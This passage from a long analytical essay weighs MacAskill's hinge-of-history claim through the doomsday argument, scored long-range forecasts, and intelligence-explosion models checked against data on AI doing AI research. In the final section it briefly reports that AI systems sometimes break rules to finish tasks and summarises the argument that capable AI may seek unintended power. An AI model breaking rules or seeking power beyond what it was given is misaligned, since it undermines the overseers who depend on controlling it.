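The cancellation is exact whatever the totals are, because our existence multiplies the odds by the same ratio that our birth rank divides them by. According to Bostrom, Dennis Dieks used something like this objection in 1992, and other critics proved the exact cancellation two years later. The physicist Olum defends the objection in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, arguing that we should treat possible observers the same way as actual ones.

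Bostrom rejected the self-indication assumption because of what it implies when people do not know their birth rank. He illustrated this with the story of the presumptuous philosopher, to whom Lewis and Ord compared MacAskill. In the story, physicists in 2100 have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, one implying a universe with a trillion trillion observers and the other a universe with a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment, because the self-indication assumption already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely to be true. Knowing their birth rank would cancel this effect, but nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. Worse, the assumption would make us certain that the universe is infinite if we gave that any chance beforehand.

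Bostrom also thought the assumption misdescribed our evidence, because you could never have discovered that you did not exist. The assumption would be reasonable if somebody had picked you from a list of all possible people and then checked whether you existed, since that check could have failed.

*The Noonday Argument* (2021) and *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) both describe a counterpart to the presumptuous philosopher, who accepts self-sampling but not self-indication. If the physicists also knew that humans were the first observers anywhere, this philosopher would tell them, again without an experiment, that the theory with fewer observers was a trillion times as likely. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) had already described other bizarre consequences of self-sampling, including apparent psychic powers. For example, if the first couple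 on Earth know that having a child will lead to billions of descendants, self-sampling makes them almost certain that they will not conceive. The absurdity of the presumptuous philosopher is therefore a weak reason to prefer self-sampling alone.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that the self-indication assumption does not remove the danger. If we are uncertain how observers are distributed through space, the assumption favours a universe with more observers in total but does not change how many we should expect here. He estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century, with or without it.

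The dispute also affects the hinge of history claim. Someone who accepts self-sampling alone, and takes MacAskill's prior from it, should also accept that the vast future his claim requires is very improbable. Adding self-indication makes a vast future believable again and doesn't change MacAskill's calculation, because the chance of being among the m most influential of n people is still m/n. But anyone who adds self-indication must also accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

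### A random member of what?

Self-sampling requires choosing a reference class, the group of which one counts as a random member. It might include Neanderthals, intelligent aliens or thinking machines. Leslie doubted that much depended on this choice. He thought people could choose the class to suit their question, and could even count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human. But if the class can be chosen freely, its end need not be a disaster. For example, the class of people who have heard of the doomsday argument began only in the 1980s and could end because everyone lost interest.

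Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) defend this relaxed attitude in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They keep the division by the total that produces the doomsday argument. They show that if we enlarge the class from our own species to the whole genus *Homo*, our evidence bears on both the size of the genus and our species' share of it, and the two calculations are consistent. They conclude that the choice of class does not affect any substantive result, provided that the class is large enough for the question.

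However, counting beings outside our species can greatly change what we can infer from a birth rank. Suppose we knew that 200 trillion aliens existed, regardless of the total number of humans, and we counted them in the class. The class would then have 200.2 trillion members under the smaller human total and 400 trillion under the larger. The Bayes factor would drop from 1,000 to about 2, and a prior of 1% for the smaller total would rise only to about 2%. Brewer and colleagues can allow for this because they let a person's prior beliefs connect the number of humans with humans' share of the class. The calculation stays consistent, but the answer now depends on what the person believes about aliens.

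Other knowledge about aliens could remove the effect. Bostrom supposes we know that the universe contains a million civilisations of 200 billion people and a million of 200 trillion. Most people belong to the large civilisations, which exactly offsets the low probability of being early in one. Merely suspecting that aliens exist would not remove the effect, since we would not know how many of their civilisations were short-lived.

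### Nobody drew us from an urn

Many people's first objection to the argument is that a birth rank is not a random draw. Nobody mixed up all the humans who will ever live and picked one out, and it is hard to see how you could have been born in the sixteenth century, let alone the sixtieth. Bostrom answered that self-sampling is only a rule for assigning probabilities and involves no such process. Brewer and colleagues make a similar point with a game show in which a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant can give each door a probability of one third without believing that anyone placed the prize at random.

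This reply answers the worry about sixteenth-century selves, but it does not show that the probabilities for different birth ranks have to be equal. With the urns, we can show a doubter that each ball in an urn must be equally likely to be drawn. Someone who says that ball 7 was equally likely to come from either urn will admit that, before seeing the number, they would have given 7 a chance of one in ten if the urn was small and one in a million if it was large. To make the same argument about birth ranks, we need a situation in which the doubter knows everything relevant except their own rank. Bostrom tried to construct one by imagining a person who believes that there are a million intelligent species and doesn't know their own rank among all the members of those species. But that person still knows that they are about the 60 billionth human (Bostrom's estimate of the number born so far),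 and can refuse to treat that rank as random. Bostrom concluded that people without the intuition behind the doomsday argument had not yet been given a compelling reason to accept it.

The difficulty is a form of Glymour's problem of old evidence. We have always known roughly where we come in human history, so it is unclear what we would have believed if we had not known.

The statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006 that we take into account everything we know, including all our memories, without treating ourselves as a random sample. Learning that somebody with your memories exists at birth rank 100 billion rules out any total number of humans below 100 billion and has no other effect, so the Bayes factor between totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion is 1. Neal also objected that the last survivor of a catastrophe could apply the doomsday argument in reverse and infer that few people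 had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference, but say that a real survivor would have far better evidence about the past.

They think Neal's method has a worse problem. A woman who has spent her whole life in a prison cell might wonder how often life arises on habitable planets. If her prior is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, Neal's method makes her 99.9% sure, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one in a thousand such planets. Like the presumptuous philosopher, she has answered a scientific question without observing the world outside. Under their own method, her existence is evidence only against life being so rare that probably nobody would exist anywhere.

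### How much a factor of 1,000 is worth

Everyone in this dispute can do the arithmetic, and they get very different answers from the same birth rank:

| Rule | Bayes factor for the smaller total | A prior of 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among humans | 1,000 | 91% |
| Self-sampling among humans and 200 trillion aliens | 2 | 2% |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | 1 | 1% |
| Neal's method | 1 | 1% |

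A reader who cannot decide between these rules might average their answers, weighted by how much they trust each one. If they give self-sampling among humans a 10% chance of being the right rule and otherwise think that birth rank makes no difference, their probability for the smaller total is 10% of 91% plus 90% of 1%, which comes to 10%. The argument's effective Bayes factor is then 11. If the calculated factor had been a trillion instead of 1,000, their probability would still be only 11%. Once the calculated factor is large, the final probability depends almost entirely on how much the reader trusts the rule. Leslie's move from 5% to 40% is about what we would expect from someone who gave the full calculation a little better than a one in three chance of being right.

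Observation probably can't show how much trust the rule deserves. A Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly wrong, but Bostrom pointed out that if all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth ever to live, 90% of them will be right. Those who are wrong all live before those who are right, so people early in a long history would see a long run of failures whether or not the argument is sound.

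That leaves criticism, and philosophers, physicists and statisticians have criticised the doomsday argument a great deal. By 2002, Bostrom had met over a hundred objections, many of them mutually inconsistent, and often from people who seemed extremely confident they had found the flaw. He believed the argument failed but still thought most of the objections were mistaken. Olum answered the argument with the self-indication assumption. In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) replied that Olum's defence of that assumption was unsuccessful and that one could consistently reject both the assumption and the argument. More than twenty years later, Brewer and colleagues were again defending the division by the total that Neal had tried to remove.

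MacAskill gave the arguments for the hinge of history claim less weight because they had received little outside criticism. The doomsday argument has received criticism for more than three decades, and a well-informed reader can still defend a Bayes factor of 1 or of 1,000. Critics have at least found that the disagreement is about whether people's own existence is evidence of a large population, and which beings they should count themselves among.

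## How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

One way to judge informal arguments about the distant future is to check how often past ones turned out to be right. MacAskill thought their record was poor. In his 2019 post he listed technologies that people had feared too much, including trains, bicycles, nuclear power and, because of the manure, horse-drawn carts. He admitted that these were only anecdotes, and wanted someone to count how often people overreact and underreact to new technology.

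Nobody seems to have made that count, but several researchers have scored old forecasts. The best of these studies comes close to measuring a Bayes factor.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked the 1997 group about changes to national borders. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports how accurate the forecasts were.

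The main scoring rule was the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On proliferation, the experts averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, the experts easily beat a rule that gave every country the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no detectable difference, though both groups still beat the same rule. Errors grew with time on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders.

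The published counts also give a rough Bayes factor if any forecast above 50% is treated as a prediction that the event would happen and forecasts of exactly 50% are left out. The factor is the first column of percentages divided by the second.

| Forecasters | Predicted, when it happened | Predicted, when it didn't | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, experts | 74% | 1.9% | 39 |
| Proliferation, others | 41% | 2.2% | 19 |
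| Borders, experts | 37% | 1.8% | 20 |
| Borders, others | 34% | 2.0% | 17 |

So for a reader who knew only that a country was on Tetlock's list, an expert's prediction that it would acquire nuclear weapons was much stronger evidence than MacAskill's barely significant trial. A factor of 39 would raise the probability of the hinge of history claim from 1% to over 10%, but it would not be enough to reach 10% from 0.1%.

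That is encouraging, but it depends on very few events. The experts' successful predictions were all about India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries whose nuclear status changed. Most newspaper readers in 1988 already knew that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons, so they would have learned less from the experts than the table implies. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects with known causes to give forecasters what they called a sporting chance. They also acknowledge that the samples were small, the test of expertise was crude, and the forecasters had only about a minute per country.

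One important fault is that forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. We therefore can't tell from the study whether anyone could distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in a million, which is the skill that MacAskill's argument is about.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. On average, the proliferation experts put the chance at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No nuclear weapons were used in combat in those 25 years, so the experts scored better. But that outcome was 89% likely on the experts' forecast and 82% likely on the others', so it favours the experts by a Bayes factor of only about 1.1. If nuclear weapons had been used before 2007, the others would have scored better. Over a century, the two groups' forecasts were almost the same, at 40% and 42%. The forecasters differed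 according to their theory of deterrence. Those who thought deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities at every range, and 25 years without nuclear use is very weak evidence of whether they were wrong.

People are also inconsistent about how risk builds up. A steady 1% risk each year becomes a 63% risk over a century, because the chance of avoiding the event every year is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within 5 years raised that figure too little for 10 and 25 years. The proliferation experts came closest to the correct figures. The average of everyone's answers was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, especially over 25 years, because averaging reduces errors that people make independently.

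### Why most old forecasts are hard to score

Tetlock designed his questions so that someone could later score the answers, which most people who forecast the distant future haven't done. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and reported in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) that he had learned little from them. He also commissioned a new study, but advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

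Vague wording makes some earlier forecasts hard to score. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to check, and it was about 10 parts per million too high. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their track records hard to judge. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is excellent for someone who claimed to be 50% sure of each one, but terrible for someone who claimed to be 90% sure. In most of the forecasting exercises Muehlhauser found, nobody seems to have had a firm plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

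Arguments about the long-run future often have the same defects. There is no agreed test for the claim that "this century will fix the values of the whole future", and its defenders seldom give it a probability. Muehlhauser's finding is a reason to be unsure about the record of long-range forecasts, but it doesn't support MacAskill's stronger claim that the record is bad. People often support that claim by citing Tetlock's earlier work as showing that expert accuracy fell towards chance after about five years. When Muehlhauser rechecked the figures, he found that the fall was smaller than he had assumed.

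Karnofsky took a simpler approach and hired Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to defend his claims about this century against a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future when we don't just pick the ones who became famous for being right. The three writers were famous for their stories, but Arb scored only their non-fiction. In about eight weeks, its researchers collected 475 files, roughly a third of the writers' published non-fiction, and picked out hundreds of predictions, almost all about events at least 30 years ahead. They marked each prediction right or wrong and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on).

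Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, reported that Asimov was right about half the time, often on predictions that were far from obvious. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that people in 2014 would read documents on their telephone screens, but wrongly predicted that their kitchen appliances would run on radioactive batteries. Clarke had a similar success rate on less impressive predictions, and Heinlein was right about 35% of the time. Heinlein made contradictory predictions about whether the common cold would be cured, so one of them had to be right.

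Karnofsky called the results mediocre but not hopeless. Readers who checked the scoring disagreed with some of it, and he disagreed with one of the difficulty ratings himself. The larger problem is that the value of a 50% success rate as evidence depends on how often such predictions would come true anyway. The fact that Asimov made a prediction had a Bayes factor of 19 if only one in twenty guesses of that kind comes true, but a factor of 1 if half do. Karnofsky mentions two other studies that found success rates of 76% and 37%, which he says are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

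Karnofsky concluded that even if forecasts about AI are no better than Heinlein's, the idea that this is the most important century still deserves to be taken seriously. That is true for someone who starts with a probability of 10%, but someone who starts at 0.1%, MacAskill's own figure for the hinge of history claim, would reach only about 2% with a source as good as Asimov on the generous reading. Karnofsky expects modern forecasts to be better than the writers' casual guesses, because people have spent far longer weighing the arguments and now state their uncertainty. That is plausible, but people can also put the extra effort into defending a favourite idea. Those who have graded futurists more harshly than Arb did say that the worst futurists apply one big idea to every subject, such as imminent environmental collapse or nearly infinite wealth, and do badly whether or not the idea is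 correct.

All of these studies scored predictions, most of which came with no argument. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came closer to testing arguments in a 2014 paper on five famous claims about AI. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that their dates for future AI were unreliable, but they gave the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus a good deal of credit. In 1965, when many researchers expected rapid progress, Dreyfus argued that it would stall because programs that follow explicit rules lack the background sense of what matters that people bring to a problem. He was largely right for the next few decades. His argument was partly empirical. He had looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found an early success followed by a slowdown in each. The part of his argument based on this record has held up much better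 than his broader doubts about what digital computers could ever do.

### Malthus, Szilard and Drexler

Thomas Malthus, Leo Szilard and Eric Drexler all made arguments based on repeated doubling before the decisive evidence existed, and all three got the arithmetic right.

In 1798 Malthus, an English clergyman, argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, as North America's had, while food production could at best rise by the same fixed amount every 25 years. Starting with seven million people in Britain and just enough food for them, he calculated that after a century there would be food for 35 million people, but an unchecked population would reach 112 million. He concluded that hunger, disease or fewer births would always hold the population down, and that most people could never become much better off.

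MacAskill's complaint does not apply to Malthus, who had data from America, a trend and a clear mechanism, and soon had plenty of hostile critics. His theory fits much of the history before 1798 quite well. Yet by 1901 Britain had about 37 million people, who on average lived better than their great-grandparents. Farmers had raised their yields, ships brought grain from other continents, and couples had begun to have fewer children. Malthus had good evidence that population could double but hardly any for his limit on food production, which he thought was as generous as anyone could reasonably ask.

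In September 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed power from atoms as moonshine. That month Szilard saw that if some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could keep doubling. After 80 doublings, a single neutron would become about 10^24, and the energy released could drive a power station or destroy a city. He had no data showing that such an element existed. He tested several candidates without success, and by December 1938 he was ready to give up his patent on the idea. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. In 1939 he and others measured the neutrons that uranium released and found more than two for each atom split.

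Drexler, an American engineer, imagined machines the size of bacteria that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he calculated that if a machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds, there would be 68 billion machines after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of materials first. He warned that tough versions of these machines might escape and consume the living world, a disaster that became known as grey goo. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix revised the warning. They argued that nobody would need to build a replicator that could survive in the wild, because factories could use fixed machinery that couldn't. They thought such a replicator was very unlikely to arise by accident, though someone could still build one on purpose.

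| | What doubles | The doubtful premise | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus, 1798 | People, every 25 years | Food supply can rise only by a fixed amount | False |
| Szilard, 1933 | Neutrons, in a tiny fraction of a second | Some element releases more neutrons than it absorbs | True, as measurements showed in 1939 |
| Drexler, 1986 | Machines, every 1,000 seconds | Industry will build machines that can live in the wild | Untested, and later doubted by Drexler |

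All three forecasts described a mechanism, so that alone can't explain why Szilard's did better. Physicists understood every step of his mechanism except one, and they could test that one in a laboratory within a few years. Before 1939, a careful reader should have been nearly certain that a chain reaction would follow if the right element existed, but quite unsure whether it did. Malthus's doubtful premise was about what farmers and inventors would do over the next hundred years, which no experiment in 1798 could have settled. Drexler's was about what engineers would choose to build, and he corrected it by thinking harder about factories, without any new observation of a replicator. This counts in favour of informal reasoning, because it shows that people can find mistakes in an informal argument by thinking further, although Drexler took 18 years to correct this one.

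The value lock-in view includes a similar process, in which each improvement to a machine helps it find the next. As with Malthus's argument, the doubtful part is how long this can continue before something slows it down.

### The forecasts people remember

We can't learn how often such arguments succeed from three cases chosen because they are well known. We remember Szilard because of the atomic bomb. If uranium had released one neutron per atom instead of more than two, few people outside the history of physics would know about his patent. Malthus is famous partly because he was wrong. Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting is possible list old forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it is impossible list the embarrassing ones.

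Suppose that 20 of 1,000 bold past arguments about the future were right. If we remember half of the right ones but only one in fifty of the wrong ones, we will remember ten that were right and about twenty that were wrong. About a third of such arguments will seem to succeed, though the true figure is 2%. If we instead tended to remember spectacular failures, we would underestimate the success rate. Karnofsky's method is a sensible response because he chose the three writers for a reason that had little to do with their accuracy, though he did glance at a few of their predictions first.

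Choosing better forecasters can't make up for the shortage of results. Tetlock's longest completed forecasts covered 25 years, and most of those that Arb scored covered between 30 and 50 or so, whereas the hinge of history claim is about how the present compares with millions of years to come. The arguments we can already check are mostly the ones with early deadlines. Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction, but a failed one can still discredit the method behind it, as when a preacher calculates the date of the end of the world from scripture and the day passes uneventfully.

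### How often people have thought their own time decisive

MacAskill assumes one false alarm in the past hundred centuries, a false-positive rate of 0.01, but his list of candidates includes the times of Moses, the Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. If all eight were false alarms, and each took up one century, the rate is 8% and the Bayes factor can't exceed about 12. Even if a historian checked all hundred centuries and found exactly one false alarm, one case is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18, so the maximum Bayes factor could be anywhere from about 18 to 4,000.

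It is not even clear which cases are false alarms. MacAskill also lists several of them in the same post as periods that may really have been unusually influential, including the age that produced the major religions, the colonial period and the Second World War. Only one period can be the most influential of all, so at least seven of the eight claims to that status must be wrong. But it was not foolish to believe in 1940 that the outcome of the war would shape the world's values for a very long time. People who thought their time was very important may have been right quite often, even if those who thought it was the most important ever were almost always wrong.

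One example is Li Si's claim, quoted by MacAskill, that the king of Qin faced "one moment in ten thousand ages." Li Si warned that if the king let it pass, the rival lords would recover and form an alliance, and even a ruler with the virtues of the Yellow Emperor could not conquer them. He was a minister arguing for war, so he had a motive to exaggerate. The Qin dynasty soon fell, but later dynasties ruled a united China for much of the next two thousand years. Li Si seems to have been right that the moment mattered enormously for China, but we can't check whether it was the greatest in ten thousand ages.

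A commenter on MacAskill's post thought that Isaac Newton and the Roman poet Lucretius had both explained away real signs that their age was unusual. Newton noticed that many inventions were recent and that progress was speeding up. He supposed that humanity was young, perhaps because comets regularly wiped out intelligent species, and that people were still making up for lost time. Lucretius had similarly explained the inventiveness of Greece and Rome by saying that the world had only recently begun.

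MacAskill was right to reply that such cases don't support the hinge of history claim. If people at the real hinge might fail to notice it, they are less likely to have strong-seeming evidence even if the claim is true, which lowers the Bayes factor. If half of them would explain the signs away, MacAskill's upper limit of 100 on that factor falls to 50. But his estimate assumes that people are naturally inclined to think their own time decisive. Newton and Lucretius count against that assumption, because both had some evidence that their time was decisive and looked for another explanation.

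The economist Philip Trammell, whose work MacAskill uses on the question of when to give money, also doubted that assumption. He suspected that for most of history people thought they were living through stagnation or an endless cycle that nobody could change, and that they were right. He admitted he had no statistics, and said he would love to know what proportion of people before about 1500 thought their time was special.

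Carl Shulman answered that millenarian movements, which are religious movements that expect an imminent transformation of the world, have been fairly common. A well-known example is the followers of William Miller, an American farmer and preacher. They interpreted 2,300 days in a passage of the Book of Daniel as years, and calculated that Christ would return on 22 October 1844. Tens of thousands of people found the calculation convincing. Shulman noted that an encyclopedia's list of millenarian beliefs consisted almost entirely of religious cults, along with the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. Belief in steady progress, however, is recent, and it appeared at about the same time as steady progress itself. He therefore thought the question was whether people expect AI to transform the economy for the reasons that draw people to such cults, or for the reasons that persuade secular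 scholars.

The false-positive rate depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. Some group somewhere has probably expected the end of the age in nearly every century, so if every such group counts, the rate is close to 1 and today's arguments are worth almost nothing. If a false alarm must be an argument that would have convinced a sceptical, well-informed reader who shared none of the group's faith, then Miller no longer counts, and neither do most of the others. The second standard is fairer for a reader who judges arguments that way, but applying it takes more than a list of famous episodes. A historian would have to pick periods at random, read what educated people wrote about their own time, and record how many believed it was decisive and what reasons they gave.

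## Arguments about advanced AI compared with what has since been observed

When MacAskill complained that informal arguments used no data, he was thinking mainly of arguments about advanced AI, which nobody had built in 2019. Companies have since built AI systems that write software, help with research and sometimes break rules to finish a task, so we can now check some of the arguments' premises. According to one argument, AI able to improve AI will set off an intelligence explosion. According to another, capable AI will try to gain power that nobody meant it to have. The value lock-in view, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe it, draws on both arguments.

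### Good's machine

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he thought, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

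In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument into three premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. The premises are that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he assumed that neither nuclear war nor a decision to stop would prevent them.

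For the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. For the second, he argued that engineers can usually improve whatever method they used to build a program. The third rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original machine. But Chalmers admitted that returns might diminish, with a gain of 10% leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

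In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the same issue in a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. In one of his examples, people put in a constant effort and the system's intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I. Then the system starts to do its own design work. If we set I to 1 at the moment when it contributes as much as the people do, the formula becomes:

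dI/dt = k × (1 + I) × I, where k = ln 2 ÷ 18 per month

The system's intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. In the table, the starting speed stays the same and only the assumption about recalcitrance changes.

| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
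| stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| rises in proportion | 15 months | 2,100 years |

Someone who watched only the first doubling would have trouble telling these futures apart, especially without an exact way to measure intelligence. Signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development are therefore weak evidence about how far the process will go.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but disputed the assumptions about growth. Like MacAskill, he began from a low prior, arguing that it is an extraordinary claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and that it needs correspondingly strong evidence.

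His best evidence against it is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each unit of research effort achieved only about an eighteenth as much as it had at the start. This counts directly against Bostrom's example, which based its doubling time partly on the record of computer chips and assumed that the research effort behind that record had been roughly constant.

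Thorstad also pointed to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms will slow some improvements. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than hardware improves. Chips in 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as chips in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

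Thorstad found little support for the other side. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by saying that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. That is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and it doesn't show whether growth will last. On that point, Thorstad recalled a 1960 model in which the world's population would grow ever faster and become infinite in 2026.

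Diminishing returns do not settle the matter, however. A standard economic model of research is:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. A larger β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra labour brings more progress. If machines do the research, and the amount they can do grows in proportion to A, then A replaces L and the growth rate of technology becomes A^(λ − β), which rises as technology improves if λ is larger than β. Progress can then accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because the added research labour raises the growth rate by more than the added difficulty lowers it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the ratio λ/β the returns to research and notes that it is hard to estimate for leading AI systems.

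Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also accounted for how different kinds of research affect one another and how economic growth affects research budgets. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors led to explosive growth within six years.

Thorstad could accept all of this. He argued that nobody had shown the feedback to be strong enough for an explosion, not that diminishing returns made one impossible, and he acknowledged that some models of an explosion already include diminishing returns. But the claim he criticized is more extreme than the value lock-in view needs. If bottlenecks limited AI research to ten times its present speed, researchers would still make a decade of progress in a year, which might be enough to put one company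 or country far ahead of the rest.

### Hanson's rule

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about how to settle such questions in late 2008, in a long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They agreed on more than people tend to remember. Hanson thought growth might become far faster because it had done so before. Farming cut the economy's doubling time from hundreds of thousands of years to about a thousand, and industry cut it to about fifteen. A third change of that size would cut it to between a week and a month. But he expected many firms and countries to share the growth, as they had in the past, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single small project might outstrip everyone else.

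This disagreement rested on a dispute about method. Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent new theories and concepts, so people should test them on near cases, where they know a lot, before applying them to far ones. When companies asked him, as they sometimes did, whether betting markets could forecast the distant future, he said yes, but that anyone who doubted such markets should test them on short-range questions, where there are many similar forecasts to compare. Likewise, he thought a physicist who invents a new kind of matter to explain the empty regions between galaxies should ask where to find some nearby. He objected to Yudkowsky that concepts such as "recursion" had not yet been shown to help explain any ordinary case of growth.

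Yudkowsky answered that the past record came from economies run by human brains, whose basic design had hardly changed in that time. He argued that a curve fitted to that record is no guide once machines can redesign their own intelligence. He preferred to reason about causes, though he admitted that this would give only rough conclusions. One of his comparisons was with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in it led to about 1.0006 further neutrons on average, which was enough for the reaction to keep growing.

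The reactor shows that small changes can have large effects, but it also supports Hanson's rule. Fermi's team first built many smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction. They measured how close each one came and used the results to predict how large the final pile had to be. They had therefore tested their theory on near cases before applying it to a far one, a pile that could sustain a reaction, which nobody had built before.

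In 2008, Hanson thought machines mainly lacked knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common sense by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc and thought the key was a better design for the mind itself. Today's leading systems do contain enormous amounts of knowledge, but they absorb it from text through a fairly simple, general learning method, so each man was about half right. Developing these systems has taken vast sums and several competing companies, which looks more like the future Hanson described than like a small team's sudden breakthrough.

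### AI in AI research

The near case that Hanson asked for now exists, because AI companies use their own systems for research. In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research its model Claude was doing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without any human. At level 4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. Claude worked at that level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did not reach level 5 in any area.

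That is a remarkable rise for six months, but the share of work that an AI leads doesn't measure how fast research is going. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad expected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had become the slowest step because Claude was writing code faster than people could review it.

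Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether the feedback from AI ability to AI research was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In recent years, the efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind them have each roughly tripled every year. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. So progress could keep its pace without more people or computers if 7 extra points were enough to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

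Cunningham and colleagues compared two versions of Claude, 16 points apart, to estimate how much each point has added to engineers' productivity. When the older version appeared in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high.

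In Fermi's terms, each unit of progress leads to about 0.56 of a unit more, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units. The chain dies out by itself, but it still amplifies the progress made with outside money and effort.

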